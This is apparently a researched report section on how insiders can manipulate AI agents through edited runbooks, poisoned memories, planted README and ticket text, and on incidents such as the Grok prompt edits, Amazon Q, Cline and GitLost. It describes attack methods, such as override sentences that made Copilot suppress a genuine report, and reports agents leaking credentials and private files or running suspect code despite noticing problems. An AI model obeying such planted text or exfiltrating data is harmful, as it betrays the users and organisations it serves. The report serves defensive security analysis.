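A few days later, an engineer asks an agent to release a new version, and the agent's harness searches the company's documents for instructions. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) for this. An indexing program has already cut the documents into chunks and stored a list of numbers representing each chunk's meaning. The harness converts the request into numbers in the same way, finds the chunks whose numbers are closest and adds their text to what the model receives. A coding agent may instead open files by name or search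 them for a word. In either case, the person who edited the runbook doesn't need to know who will ask for a release, or when.

The edited line is now in the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output, along with the engineer's request. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that these systems deliberately combine instructions and data in one context. An agent that ignored every instruction in a document could not follow a runbook. The line has often lost its provenance by this point, because the wiki stored an author and a date but the harness may pass on only the words.

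The model then outputs a tool call, and the harness runs it with the engineer's credentials or those of a service account. The production logs will list the release under the engineer or the agent and will contain no record of the person who edited the page.

Finally, the agent writes something back, such as a summary when it closes the ticket, an update to the runbook or a note in its memory. Another agent may later read that text, which will then appear to come from a trusted service. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) analyses a case of one agent misleading another in MetaGPT, a system whose agents take different roles in a software team. An architect agent writes a specification file to disk, an attacker alters it, and an engineer agent reads the file and writes code for the altered task.

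People can also add text to shared content without editing it directly. If a customer submits a form with odd contents, a program may copy them into an error log that a debugging agent later reads. *LogJack* (2026) tests attacks through cloud logs, including fake error reports with repair steps that supposedly come from an official runbook.

### Planted instructions and planted false facts

A planted instruction tells an agent to do something its user did not ask for, such as attaching a password file to a reply. A planted false fact is a wrong statement that the agent relies on while doing what its user asked. For example, if a runbook requires at least 20 servers to stay up during a release, someone could change the 20 to a 2. The agent would then follow the runbook, take down too many servers at once and leave the site unable to handle normal traffic.

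*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) lists three common ways to filter for planted instructions: blocking known phrases, matching patterns and asking a second model whether the text contains an attack. Attackers can often get around these filters by rewording or encoding the instruction, but there is still an instruction to detect. The altered runbook contains no new command. Many runbooks contain the number 2, and only someone who knows the system could tell that it is wrong here.

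A false fact is also easier to excuse than a hidden instruction. An employee who typed 2 instead of 20 can apologise for the slip, much as the wartime sabotage manual advised, but one caught hiding text addressed to AI systems would have trouble explaining it. However, a false fact gives the attacker less control than an instruction, which can be used to request anything the agent is able to do. A false fact can only alter something the agent was already going to do, and it may conflict with correct information elsewhere.

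Planted facts can be data as well as prose. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that chooses software libraries by how often they have worked in the past. An attacker submits false reports that a secure library failed and a malicious one succeeded, and the agent begins to recommend the malicious one.

*Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) tested false reference material on AI agents that look for exploitable flaws in software. Agents dismissed real vulnerabilities after reading material that acknowledged a type of flaw but described it as harmless because of practical constraints. Other material led agents to pursue an attack route that did not exist, or named the right flaw but explained it incorrectly. A company that used such an agent to check its own software might receive a clean report and have no reason to question it.

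The distinction isn't always sharp, because a runbook is a list of instructions, so a false step in it is both false information and an instruction. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes an operating procedure with an extra step that tells the agent to include an access key and a database password in an outgoing reply, supposedly to reconcile records. The agent treats the step as routine and sends the credentials. A filter might flag a request for passwords but would be less likely to flag two ordinary steps in the wrong order.

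### How much authority can one edit reach?

An access list shows what people may do directly, but not what they might get an agent to do. A person's possible authority can be defined as their own permissions plus those of every agent that reads something they can edit. Let P(x) be the permissions held by a person or agent x, E(u) the content that person u can edit, and R(a) the content that agent a may read. Then:

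possible authority of u = P(u) ∪ P(a₁) ∪ P(a₂) ∪ …

where a₁, a₂ and so on are all the agents for which R(a) overlaps with E(u). Agents also write, so anything these agents can edit should be added to E(u), and the calculation repeated until the total stops growing. Otherwise it would miss a weak agent that updates a page read by a powerful one.

Suppose 12 people at a company have permission to deploy software. A deployment agent has the same permission and reads a runbook that 300 people can edit, including those 12. An auditor who checks the access list will count 12 people, but all 300 editors may be able to cause a deployment by changing what the agent reads. Connecting the agent to the runbook gave the other 288 people this possible authority without changing anyone's permissions.

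The larger group is riskier even if almost everyone in it is honest. If one employee in 1,000 intends harm or has lost control of their account, the chance of at least one such person is about 1.2% among the 12 and about 26% among the 300.

An employee can exploit some agents without editing any text. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that runs under company-wide credentials and can fetch source code at the request of employees who have no access to the repository. The calculation covers this case if the request counts as content that the employee can edit.

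Possible authority is an upper bound on what someone can achieve through agents. The agent may never open the page, or may read the planted text and ignore it. A person may have to approve the release, or the deployment tool may reject a setting as low as 2. The agent may also be allowed to deploy code but not to choose which code.

The bound is only as accurate as the lists it is calculated from. If an agent can use keys it finds in files, its permissions include whatever those keys open. The calculation also leaves out routes that don't involve agents, such as a human engineer acting on the altered runbook.

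An attack that is unlikely to succeed on any one run can become likely to succeed over many. Suppose the agent opens the runbook in 20% of releases and acts on the planted line 10% of those times, so 2% of releases go wrong. Over 50 independent releases, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a model that ignores a line once is likely to ignore it again. Experiments can measure how often agents read planted text and how often they then act on it.

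### ConfusedPilot and the untrusted employee

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this threat from inside a company. It tested Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant that answers questions using a company's documents. The attacker is an employee who can only save a document to the shared drive and make it available to colleagues. The title refers to Hardy's confused deputy, with Copilot as the deputy.

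In the researchers' invented company, a regional manager's report shows that jacket sales are rising. A saleswoman who wants to damage the business in that region writes a conflicting report in which sales are falling. When the sales director asked about sales, Copilot presented both reports and linked to each. The researchers counted this attack as a failure because the director would presumably have noticed the contradiction and looked into it.

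The saleswoman then added a sentence claiming that her report overrode all others, and Copilot gave only the false figures, without mentioning the manager's report. When she added another sentence asking Copilot not to cite the document for privacy reasons, the link to her report disappeared too. In another test, she marked her report as confidential, and Copilot refused to answer any questions about the topic, even though the genuine report was still available.

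In this test, the false fact needed an instruction because a true version was easy to find. Many engineering settings appear on only one page, so an attacker who changes that page does not need to hide a competing document.

Copilot also continued to use a deleted document for about 42 seconds, because it searched an index that it updated only periodically. The false figures can last much longer if the director saves Copilot's answer in a new document, because Copilot may use that document as a source for later answers. The saleswoman can then delete her original, leaving a false report with the director's name on it.

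RoyChowdhury and colleagues showed how these attacks work but did not report how often they succeed. They found that a planted document took between about one and twelve minutes to affect the answers, depending on the attack and the number of documents.

### Attacks in a shared workspace

*APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attacks succeeded against 12 recent models. The attacker is again an insider who can create files in shared folders. The agents worked on 15 tasks from investment banking, law and consulting, in simulated workplaces with email, chat, calendars and 115 to 328 files per task. The researchers built 180 attacks around these tasks and ran each attack once on every model.

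The harmful actions in the tests were ones that the attacker could not perform alone. For example, the attacker might want a confidential valuation that did not exist until the agent calculated it, or might need to send a message from the victim's email account. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against six of the models.

| Model | Instruction planted in a file or message | Helper script replaced | Script supplied by the attacker | All attacks |
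|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 7% | 13% | 3% | 8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 100% | 80% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 87% | 67% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 67% | 93% | 83% | 57% |
| Average of all 12 models | 23% | 84% | 73% | 41% |

Several newer models are good at ignoring planted instructions. Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash read the planted text in 80% to 100% of runs and never acted on it. With only 30 runs per model, however, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 10%.

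The same models did badly when the user told them to use a file that the insider controlled. In the replaced-script tests, the user asked the agent to run a helper program, not knowing that the insider had replaced it. GPT-6 Astra ran the replacement and caused the harm in all 15 runs. Only Opus 5, of the 12 models, usually avoided the harm. This attack resembles a planted false fact more than a planted instruction, because the command came from an authorised user who was wrong about what the file contained.

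Agents also treated colleagues more leniently than outsiders. They often refused to email a secret outside the company but would put it in a shared folder or calendar entry that an unauthorised coworker could read, which is a serious weakness when the attacker is an insider.

The attackers needed to know little about the task. Adding a new file named after three or four keywords from the task, which a colleague could easily overhear, worked better than inserting text into a file that an agent had opened on an earlier run. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the success rate was 50% for the new file and 0% for the inserted text. The user also might not notice anything wrong with the result. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest average score on the tasks, even though a third of the attacks on it succeeded.

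### Where the 85% figure for README files comes from

An older experiment found a much higher success rate for planted instructions. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test set, ReadSecBench, from 500 GitHub README files, the pages that explain how to install and use a project. They added instructions to send a private file to an outside server, then gave samples of these pages to Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. An attack counted as successful only if the private data left the machine. The success rate reached 85% in the most effective set-up.

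Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* gives a leak rate of about 84% for direct commands and lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among those the tested agents used. The paper does not show that agents from all three companies leaked files at that rate, though a reader could easily conclude this.

Kao and colleagues tested four other models in a simulation, where they counted an attack as successful as soon as the model called a function that would have leaked data. Success rates ranged from 46% to 79%, but they warn against comparing these with the results on the real agent. They also tested four complete agent systems, and only Anthropic's sent the data out. Another, OpenDevin, issued the right command, but its isolated environment blocked the connection.

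The rate also depended heavily on what the instruction asked for. Emailing the file succeeded in only one or two of seven trials, while several ways of uploading or copying it succeeded in six or seven. With so few trials, a single run accounts for the difference between 86% and 100%.

The paper also reports that none of 15 human readers, mostly graduate students with technical backgrounds, recognised the planted instructions as an attack. The researchers had asked them to review the pages for clarity, so the result suggests that a casual reader will miss such text but is weak evidence about a reviewer who is looking for it.

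### Wrong details in ordinary project files

Bagmar and Saraf come closer to testing planted false facts in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026). They prepared small software projects with one or more bad details in otherwise ordinary files, and asked agents to install everything each project needed. The bad details included misspelt library names, untrusted download sources and old library versions with published security flaws. They tested nine combinations of model and harness, running each scenario 10 or 30 times.

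The agents caught obvious misspellings almost every time, but most combinations of model and harness accepted most of the untrusted sources. All nine combinations installed the flawed library versions in all 30 runs, even though the models had the relevant knowledge. In the Claude Code harness, Claude Opus 4.8 named the security flaw in 28 of 30 runs, but only after installing the library. When told to check versions first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused one flawed library in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 without that instruction.

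A reviewer can't tell from an old version number who put it there or why. Thousands of public projects list flawed versions, presumably because nobody has updated them, so the reviewer has little reason to suspect sabotage.

Every combination refused in every run to install an extra library recommended in a planted error message. The agents detected that the recommendation matched nothing in the project's own files. Yet most accepted untrusted download sources that appeared in those files. As in the workspace tests, the agents rejected an instruction from an unexpected place but accepted material that was part of the job. This tendency may not protect agents whose job is to act on error messages. *LogJack* attributes the success of its fake repair steps to their resemblance to legitimate ones.

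Results for a model in one harness may not apply in another. Given the same project with an untrusted download source on the local machine, Opus 4.8 caught the problem in all 10 runs in Claude Code but in 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. When the source was an outside website, Sonnet 4.6 caught the problem in none of 10 runs in Claude Code but in all 10 in Copilot CLI.

An agent may notice a problem and still go ahead. In a laboratory test reported by The Hacker News (2026), AI Now, a policy research institute, used an attack written for Sonnet 4.6. The same attack also worked, unchanged, against Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The newer models sometimes noticed that a program did not match its supposed source code, but ran it anyway.

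A project's guidance file is an especially useful place to plant text, because the harness loads it at the start of every task. Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) describes a test by Singh, Yang and Chen of Concordia University, who created 696 malicious variants of six tickets from two open-source projects. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time when they targeted AGENTS.md, a common name for a guidance file. If an agent alters that file and someone accepts the change, a person who can only write tickets has affected what later agents read. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found that such attacks were rare in real GitHub tickets but were often aimed at the maintainers' own agents.

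### False memories

Text planted in a document can affect an agent with memory long after the agent has finished with the document. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, added text to documents to make assistants store false memories about their users. In one example, the assistant remembers that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address, which belongs to the attacker. The attack works only if the assistant stores the memory, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it.

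This attack combines a planted instruction with a planted false fact. A filter might catch the document's instruction to store the memory, but the later session contains only a statement about the user's preferences, which looks like any other memory.

Models differed greatly in how often they stored false memories. When models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% of the false memories meant to influence its later actions as an agent, and Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%. The researchers tested retrieval and use separately, with memories they had placed in the store. When the new task was on a related subject, a memory manager retrieved 94% to 98% of these memories, and the models acted on 60% to 89% of those retrieved.

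The 60% to 89% range covers only the attack's third stage, using a false memory after it has been stored and retrieved. For Sonnet 4.6 with a separate program managing its memory, the rates for storing, retrieving and using a false memory were 5.5%, 94% and 60%, which multiply to a success rate of about 3% for the whole attack. Across the six models, the full success rate ranged from 3% to 66% for related tasks and from 0% to 5% for unrelated ones.

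These attacks also took more skill than most insiders are likely to have. The researchers used one AI model to write the planted text and another to criticise it, repeating this until the text worked reliably. When they tried a simpler attack, a fake user review, GPT-5.5 stored only 2.5% of the memories meant to influence its later actions. But DeepSeek V4-Pro stored 59.5%, so an insider would need little skill to attack some models.

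## What has happened when altered text reached AI tools?

Outside the laboratory, altered text has reached AI tools by two routes. One is through the product itself. Someone edited the instructions for xAI's chatbot, Grok, and an attacker inserted a destructive prompt into a release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. The other is through a public GitHub issue (a ticket) that an agent will read. Such an issue probably led to an unauthorised release of Cline, an open-source coding agent, and researchers used one in GitLost, a demonstration against GitHub's own agent service.

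| Case | Access needed at the start | Worst known result | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February and May 2025 | Ability to edit the system prompt | Slanted or bizarre answers to the public | xAI confirmed both edits, but not who made the second |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | A key with too many permissions | A destructive prompt reached users but did not run | Amazon confirmed the release and says the code failed |
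| Cline, February 2026 | Probably just a GitHub account | About 4,000 downloads of an unauthorised release | Cline confirmed the flaw and the release; the attacker's way in is an inference |
| GitLost, July 2026 | A GitHub account | Text from a private test repository became public | Demonstration only |

In none of these cases has anyone publicly proved that a particular employee was responsible.

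### Two edits to Grok's instructions

A system prompt is text that a company places before every conversation with a chatbot to guide its answers. Changing it requires no retraining, and one edit can affect every user. In February 2025, users of the social network X noticed that the system prompt for xAI's chatbot, Grok, contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk, spread misinformation. They could see the instruction because xAI let users read the prompt.

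In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee had made the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. xAI reversed the edit once people pointed it out. Babuschkin did not say when the employee had made it, but Grok 3 had come out only the week before, so the edit may have lasted no more than a few days.

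Babuschkin took the episode as a sign that the system was working, since open prompts had let users catch the problem. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, was more critical and asked publicly whether people could really change the prompt without review, VentureBeat reported. Babuschkin's account suggests that at least one person could, since it describes a well-meaning insider who skipped a step. However, xAI had good reason to prefer that explanation.

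The second edit was much more conspicuous. According to an xAI statement quoted by VentureBeat, someone made an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May to the prompt of the Grok account that answers questions on X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that users who asked about a picture of a dog or a baseball player's performance got answers about killings of white farmers. A New York Times reporter documented the behaviour the same day, and it stopped after a few hours.

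The edit harmed public information. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that people on X had spent months asking Grok to settle their arguments. The edit may also have affected Grok's answers on other topics. On 15 May, Grok questioned the established figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that this could have been a side effect of an instruction to distrust mainstream accounts, but some of the evidence for that instruction is Grok's own unreliable description of its prompt.

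It is also unclear who made the May edit. Newsday (2025) reported that an xAI employee did, but it quotes nothing from the company that identifies who was responsible. The Decoder notes that Musk had repeatedly promoted the same claims about South Africa, and suspects deliberate steering. The editor could have been following a superior's order, trying to please Musk, or trying to embarrass him.

xAI did have a review process by then, and whoever made the edit got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company did not explain how, as heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* observes. xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its system prompts on GitHub.

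Publishing the prompt helps outsiders find a suspicious line, as users did in February, provided the published prompt is the one in use. But a company can change a chatbot's answers in other ways. The Decoder reports tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training could cause such a shift without any change to the prompt. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about these other methods too.

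Both edits were discovered quickly because they were crude. The first was written in plain English that made its purpose clear, and the second caused Grok to give absurd answers in public. An instruction that slightly changed which sources Grok preferred on one technical subject would have been far harder to notice from its answers.

### The prompt that shipped with Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is available as an extension to Visual Studio Code, a code editor. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explains that the system that built the extension held a GitHub token with more permissions than it should have had. An attacker used this token, a key that a program uses instead of a password, to add code to the extension's public repository. The release process then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0.

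The added code contained a prompt meant to make an AI agent destroy data, although AWS called it only "malicious code" in its bulletin. AWS inspected the code and concluded that a syntax error prevented it from running. The company says no customer's systems changed.

If so, the prompt never reached a model, and the case provides no evidence about whether an agent would have followed it. The case does show that the release process had no effective check on what went into the product. Only the attacker's mistake prevented the attack from running. As with the birthday logic bomb in CERT's files, an attacker could correct such a mistake and try again.

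AWS revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It also withdrew 1.84.0 to prevent new installations, but copies already installed remained, so AWS had to ask those users to update. The bulletin, first published on 23 July 2025, does not give the release date or the date the attacker added the code, so it does not show how long the code went unnoticed.

### How a GitHub issue could reach Cline's release keys

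In the Amazon case, an attacker used a conventional software attack to deliver text intended for an agent. In the Cline case, the attacker probably used text sent to an agent to make a conventional attack possible.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an agent running Claude to sort and answer new issues. Cline's *Post-mortem* acknowledges that anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run commands on its host machine. The issue's title went directly into the agent's prompt.

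*Clinejection*, by security researcher Adnan Khan, shows how someone could exploit this arrangement. Khan tested a planted title on his own copy of the repository, not on Cline's. Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted command in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made.

The agent was permitted to read the code and write on issues, but not to change the code or access the keys for publishing releases. However, it ran in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, which keeps a cache of downloaded files for later jobs to reuse. The job that published Cline's nightly test version loaded software libraries from the same cache. An attacker who controlled the agent could therefore put altered libraries in the cache and wait for the nightly job to load them, which would expose that job's publishing keys. Those keys also worked for Cline's regular releases.

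A reviewer who looked only at the agent's listed permissions would have missed this route, because it ran through a shared cache that one job could write to and a more powerful job would read. Tracing the link between the jobs would have shown that any GitHub user might be able to publish Cline. The company later wrote that its set-up was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands.

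Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. He followed up by email, sent a direct message to Cline's chief executive and wrote again on 7 February, but got no substantive reply. Two days later he published his findings, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. By then the flaw had been open for 50 days, including 39 after Khan first reported it.

Someone else may already have used it. Khan found odd failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February. They showed a trace characteristic of Cacheract, a tool he had published to demonstrate cache attacks. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed him, claiming to hold working keys for two of the services that distribute Cline. He forwarded the claim to the company, which replied the next day that it had revoked all its old keys.

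While replacing its keys, Cline deleted the wrong one for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. The management page that staff used to check their work did not list the exposed key, so it showed no active keys.

### The unauthorised Cline release

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It differed from the previous version only in its version number and an added step that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent users had not asked for. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

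StepSecurity, an outside company that monitors npm for suspicious releases, detected this one at 11:40 UTC, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. That was 14 minutes after publication. An automated system had therefore spotted the problem early in the eight hours, and most of the delay was in getting the release withdrawn.

Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that StepSecurity also estimated about 4,000 downloads of the release. The program normally had around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours, so the attack seems to have reached roughly the usual number of downloaders. One person can download a package several times, and build servers download packages automatically, so the number of victims may be different. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in new copies of OpenClaw that day, which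 shows that some of the downloads did lead to installations.

Cline described the harm as low. It found no sign that anyone had taken user data, and it called OpenClaw a legitimate project that posed no security risk. StepSecurity called the added installation step malicious. The attacker could have used the same step to install something much worse. Cline had replaced the keys for its editor extension, which had millions of users, so the attacker could not publish an altered version of the extension.

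Cline has confirmed the flaw, the exposed key and the unauthorised release, but it is still an inference that the attacker got in through an issue. Khan calls the issue agent "the most obvious path" but says the original point of entry is unclear, and neither he nor Cline identifies an issue that the attacker used. Summaries such as Willison (2026), in *Clinejection*, present Khan's demonstration and the later release as one continuous attack. That account is probably right, since the method was public, the cache showed signs of tampering and the stolen key was one this method would expose.

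In response, Cline removed its issue agents and said any replacement would have read-only access and no ability to run commands. It stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing keys. It also replaced its permanent npm key with temporary credentials, so every release now carries a signed record of the source code and the automated job that produced it. Staff now have to test that a revoked key no longer works, instead of relying on a management page.

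Cline had told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval, which had reduced the risk. But anyone with the npm key could publish directly to the registry without that approval.

### GitLost and the private repository

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a team describe an automated task in ordinary language and have an AI agent carry it out. In July 2026, Noma Labs, the research arm of a company that sells AI security products, showed how a stranger could use such an agent to read private files. Levi's *GitLost* describes the attacker as "unauthenticated", although opening an issue on GitHub requires a free account.

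The attack works only if an organisation has given its agent certain triggers and permissions. In the demonstration, the agent started work when someone assigned an issue to a person. It read the issue's title and text, and it could post a public comment in reply and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. An agent that answers questions about several related projects might plausibly be set up this way.

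The researchers opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automated rule assigned the issue, which started the agent. It fetched the README files from one public and one private repository and posted both in a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but Levi tried several variations and found a small change of wording that got past them. An attacker can usually do the same, since opening another issue is free.

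This demonstration used test repositories and does not establish that anyone has stolen files from a real organisation this way. The idea was not new. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, discusses a similar attack from 2025 by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner. It used GitHub's connector for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking models to outside tools. Willison calls the underlying problem the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

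A flaw in a widely used tool can expose many projects at once. In June 2026, The Hacker News' *GitHub Actions* coverage described a flaw in Anthropic's tool for running Claude Code on GitHub. A researcher known as RyotaK found that a single GitHub issue could let an attacker take over vulnerable public repositories that used the tool. Anthropic's own repository for the tool had the same set-up, so an attacker could have altered the tool and reached the projects that depended on it.

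Reports differ on whether GitHub documented the GitLost flaw. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that the flaw had no code fix and that GitHub had not documented it. Forkast agreed that GitHub had issued no security advisory, but reported that the company had updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable set-up. Both could be right if GitHub made the update after The Next Web's report.

GitHub offers a control that would block the demonstrated attack. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains how a team can limit an agent to text from sufficiently trusted people, and to named repositories. If the minimum level is "approved", the agent can read text from an organisation's owners, members and collaborators but not from strangers. This also stops it from reading bug reports from new users, even though teams often have such an agent for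 that purpose.

The filter offers much less protection against insiders because it treats everything in a private repository as approved, including a ticket from an intern or from a support worker's stolen account. An employee could therefore try the same trick inside the company, perhaps to read a repository restricted to another team.

Teams can also test their own configurations with the open-source tool from *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), which creates temporary repositories and runs prompt injection attacks in real GitHub workflows. In Cline's case, the route from an issue to a release depended on the behaviour of GitHub's cache as well as the model's, and a test with simulated tools could easily have left out the cache's behaviour.

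### GitHub attacks that needed no AI victim

Strangers could already attack a project through its GitHub automation without an AI agent. A project may have a script that runs whenever someone opens a pull request. If the script runs with the project's keys and executes code from the pull request, a stranger can steal those keys before anyone reviews the change. This is another confused deputy problem, with an ordinary script in place of the agent.

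A campaign that researchers call prt-scan exploited this mistake in 2026. VPN Central's *New GitHub Actions attack chain hides in fake CI updates* reports that the security company Wiz counted more than 500 malicious pull requests from at least six accounts. The attacker gave them a title that suggested a routine update to the build settings. The campaign compromised at least two npm packages. A larger campaign in November used 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts to open pull requests across 61,764 repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. A maintainer who looked up the author of one of those pull requests would have found the account's owner, not the attacker.

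In another case, the attacker used AI. Between 21 and 28 February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw attacked projects belonging to Microsoft, Datadog and others, and stole keys that allowed it to change code. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) notes that the account described itself as an autonomous security agent running on Claude. An Openwall advisory (2026) attributes the attacks' success to common mistakes in the targets' scripts, such as running strangers' code and failing to check who had started a job. A human attacker could have exploited the same mistakes, but perhaps fewer of them in a week.

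Such mistakes are widespread. Datadog Security Labs found that 38% of organisations had at least one GitHub workflow vulnerable to this kind of attack. An engineer can often find the mistake by reading the script, which does the same thing every time it receives the same input. An agent is less predictable. Khan's planted title worked in every attempt, while Noma's researchers had to vary their wording, and a new model might respond differently to either.

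The damage at Cline came through an old weakness. Khan points out that cache attacks and theft of publishing keys were both well known, and that the agent made them easier to carry out. If the release job had not loaded files from a cache that less trusted jobs could write to, a planted issue could still have misled the agent, but the attacker could not have reached the publishing keys by that route.

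## Which manipulations become more dangerous with AI agents?

AI agents increase the danger of planted instructions and false documentation the most, because an agent can act on text that nobody has approved. They add much less to the danger of a logic bomb written by someone who can already release code. The table compares seven kinds of manipulation with and without agents. "Access" means the least access an attacker usually needs, and "speed" means the time from the manipulation to the first harm. A dagger (†) marks a judgement based on inference rather than a recorded case or experiment.

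| Manipulation | Agents? | Access needed | Reach | Speed | Ease of notice | Traceability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | No | Page edit, plus a person who obeys | One reader at a time† | Days† | Fairly easy† | Good | Easy if nobody obeyed |
| | Yes | A ticket, or any page an agent reads | Whatever the agent may do | Minutes | Hard for people, easier for newer models | Weaker | Text easy, leaked secrets impossible |
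| False documentation | No | Page edit | People who rely on the page | Days or weeks† | Hard | Good, but looks like a slip | Easy |
| | Yes | Same | Every agent that reads the page | Minutes | Harder† | Weaker | Harder, because agents copy text |
| Small code edits | No | A change that someone accepts | All users of the product | Days to months | Hard | Usually good | Easy once found |
| | Yes | Same, with less human scrutiny | Same | Faster† | Mixed | Weaker† | Same |
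| Disabled alerts | No | Control of the alert or its code | Every event the alert covers | Immediate | Very hard | Good if someone logs changes | Alert easy, missed events often lost† |
| | Yes | Same, or text read by an agent that manages alerts† | Same | Same | Mixed† | Weaker† | Same |
| Logic bombs | No | Usually the ability to release code | Often many servers | Delayed on purpose | Hard before, obvious after | Often good | Hard without backups |
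| | Yes | Same† | Same† | Same | Slightly easier | Same† | Same |
| Corrupted results | No | Write access to shared code or data | Everyone who uses the results | Weeks or months | Very hard | Poor | Costly |
| | Yes | Same | Wider† | Faster† | Mixed | Poorer† | Costlier† |
| Slow obstruction | No | A reviewer's role or a commenter's account | One team or project | Months | Very hard | Names clear, intent unclear | Lost time is permanent |
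| | Yes | Same | Many projects† | Days† | Easier in bulk† | Poorer† | Same |

### Reasons for the ratings

Planted instructions become more dangerous when an agent reads them. Most colleagues would presumably ask who wrote such an odd request, but an agent may carry it out within minutes using all its permissions. At Cline, the attacker probably started with only a GitHub account. The attack is also harder to trace because the production log does not record who edited the page. Deleting the text is simple, but it does not recover a secret that the agent has already sent out.

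Planting false documentation takes the same edit as it did before AI agents, but it is more dangerous when an agent reads the page instead of a person who might have doubted it. Correcting the page may not end the problem, since agents copy what they read into summaries and memory.

Someone still has to accept small code edits, and a team can still undo them easily once it finds them. Agents shorten the time from idea to release, and someone who asked an agent for a change can now plausibly blame the agent for the flaw in it. The rating for how easily the edits are noticed is mixed because AI reviewers catch some flaws, but people read less of the code.

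A disabled alert is hard to notice because an absence of alerts looks normal. In one CERT case, an insider disabled an alert by commenting out a single line, and it went unnoticed for two years. If an agent tunes noisy alerts, someone who cannot edit alerts could get an important one disabled by planting a note that describes it as a known false alarm, provided the agent acts on the note. The same agent could also trigger every alert once a week to check that it still works.

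Agents help a little with finding logic bombs. Quesma's test of AI agents on compiled programs includes hidden code with a time trigger, but the best model found only about half of the planted backdoors. Agents could also write logic bombs faster, but the administrators in CERT's files wrote them without agents. Recovery after a bomb goes off depends on backups, whether or not agents are used.

Corrupted results can stay plausible for a long time, as fast16 showed. An agent that runs experiments overnight may base several more experiments on a wrong result before anyone checks it, which would spread the error and leave more work to redo.

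Slow obstruction means delaying good work with objections, complaints or low-value requests. A person has to spend time on each one, whereas an agent can write them for many projects at once. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, reports that the account hackerbot-claw opened 16 pull requests and two issues and wrote eight comments across nine repositories in four days. The account was trying to break in rather than obstruct, but it shows the pace that is possible. Activity on that scale attracts attention, though an attacker can spread it over many accounts.

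### Who gains the most from agents

Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. This is right about permissions, since an agent can deploy software only if someone has given it that power, but it leaves out who can influence how the agent uses them. In the earlier example of a runbook with 300 editors, the 288 who cannot deploy software may gain that power through the agent, while the 12 who already can gain almost nothing.

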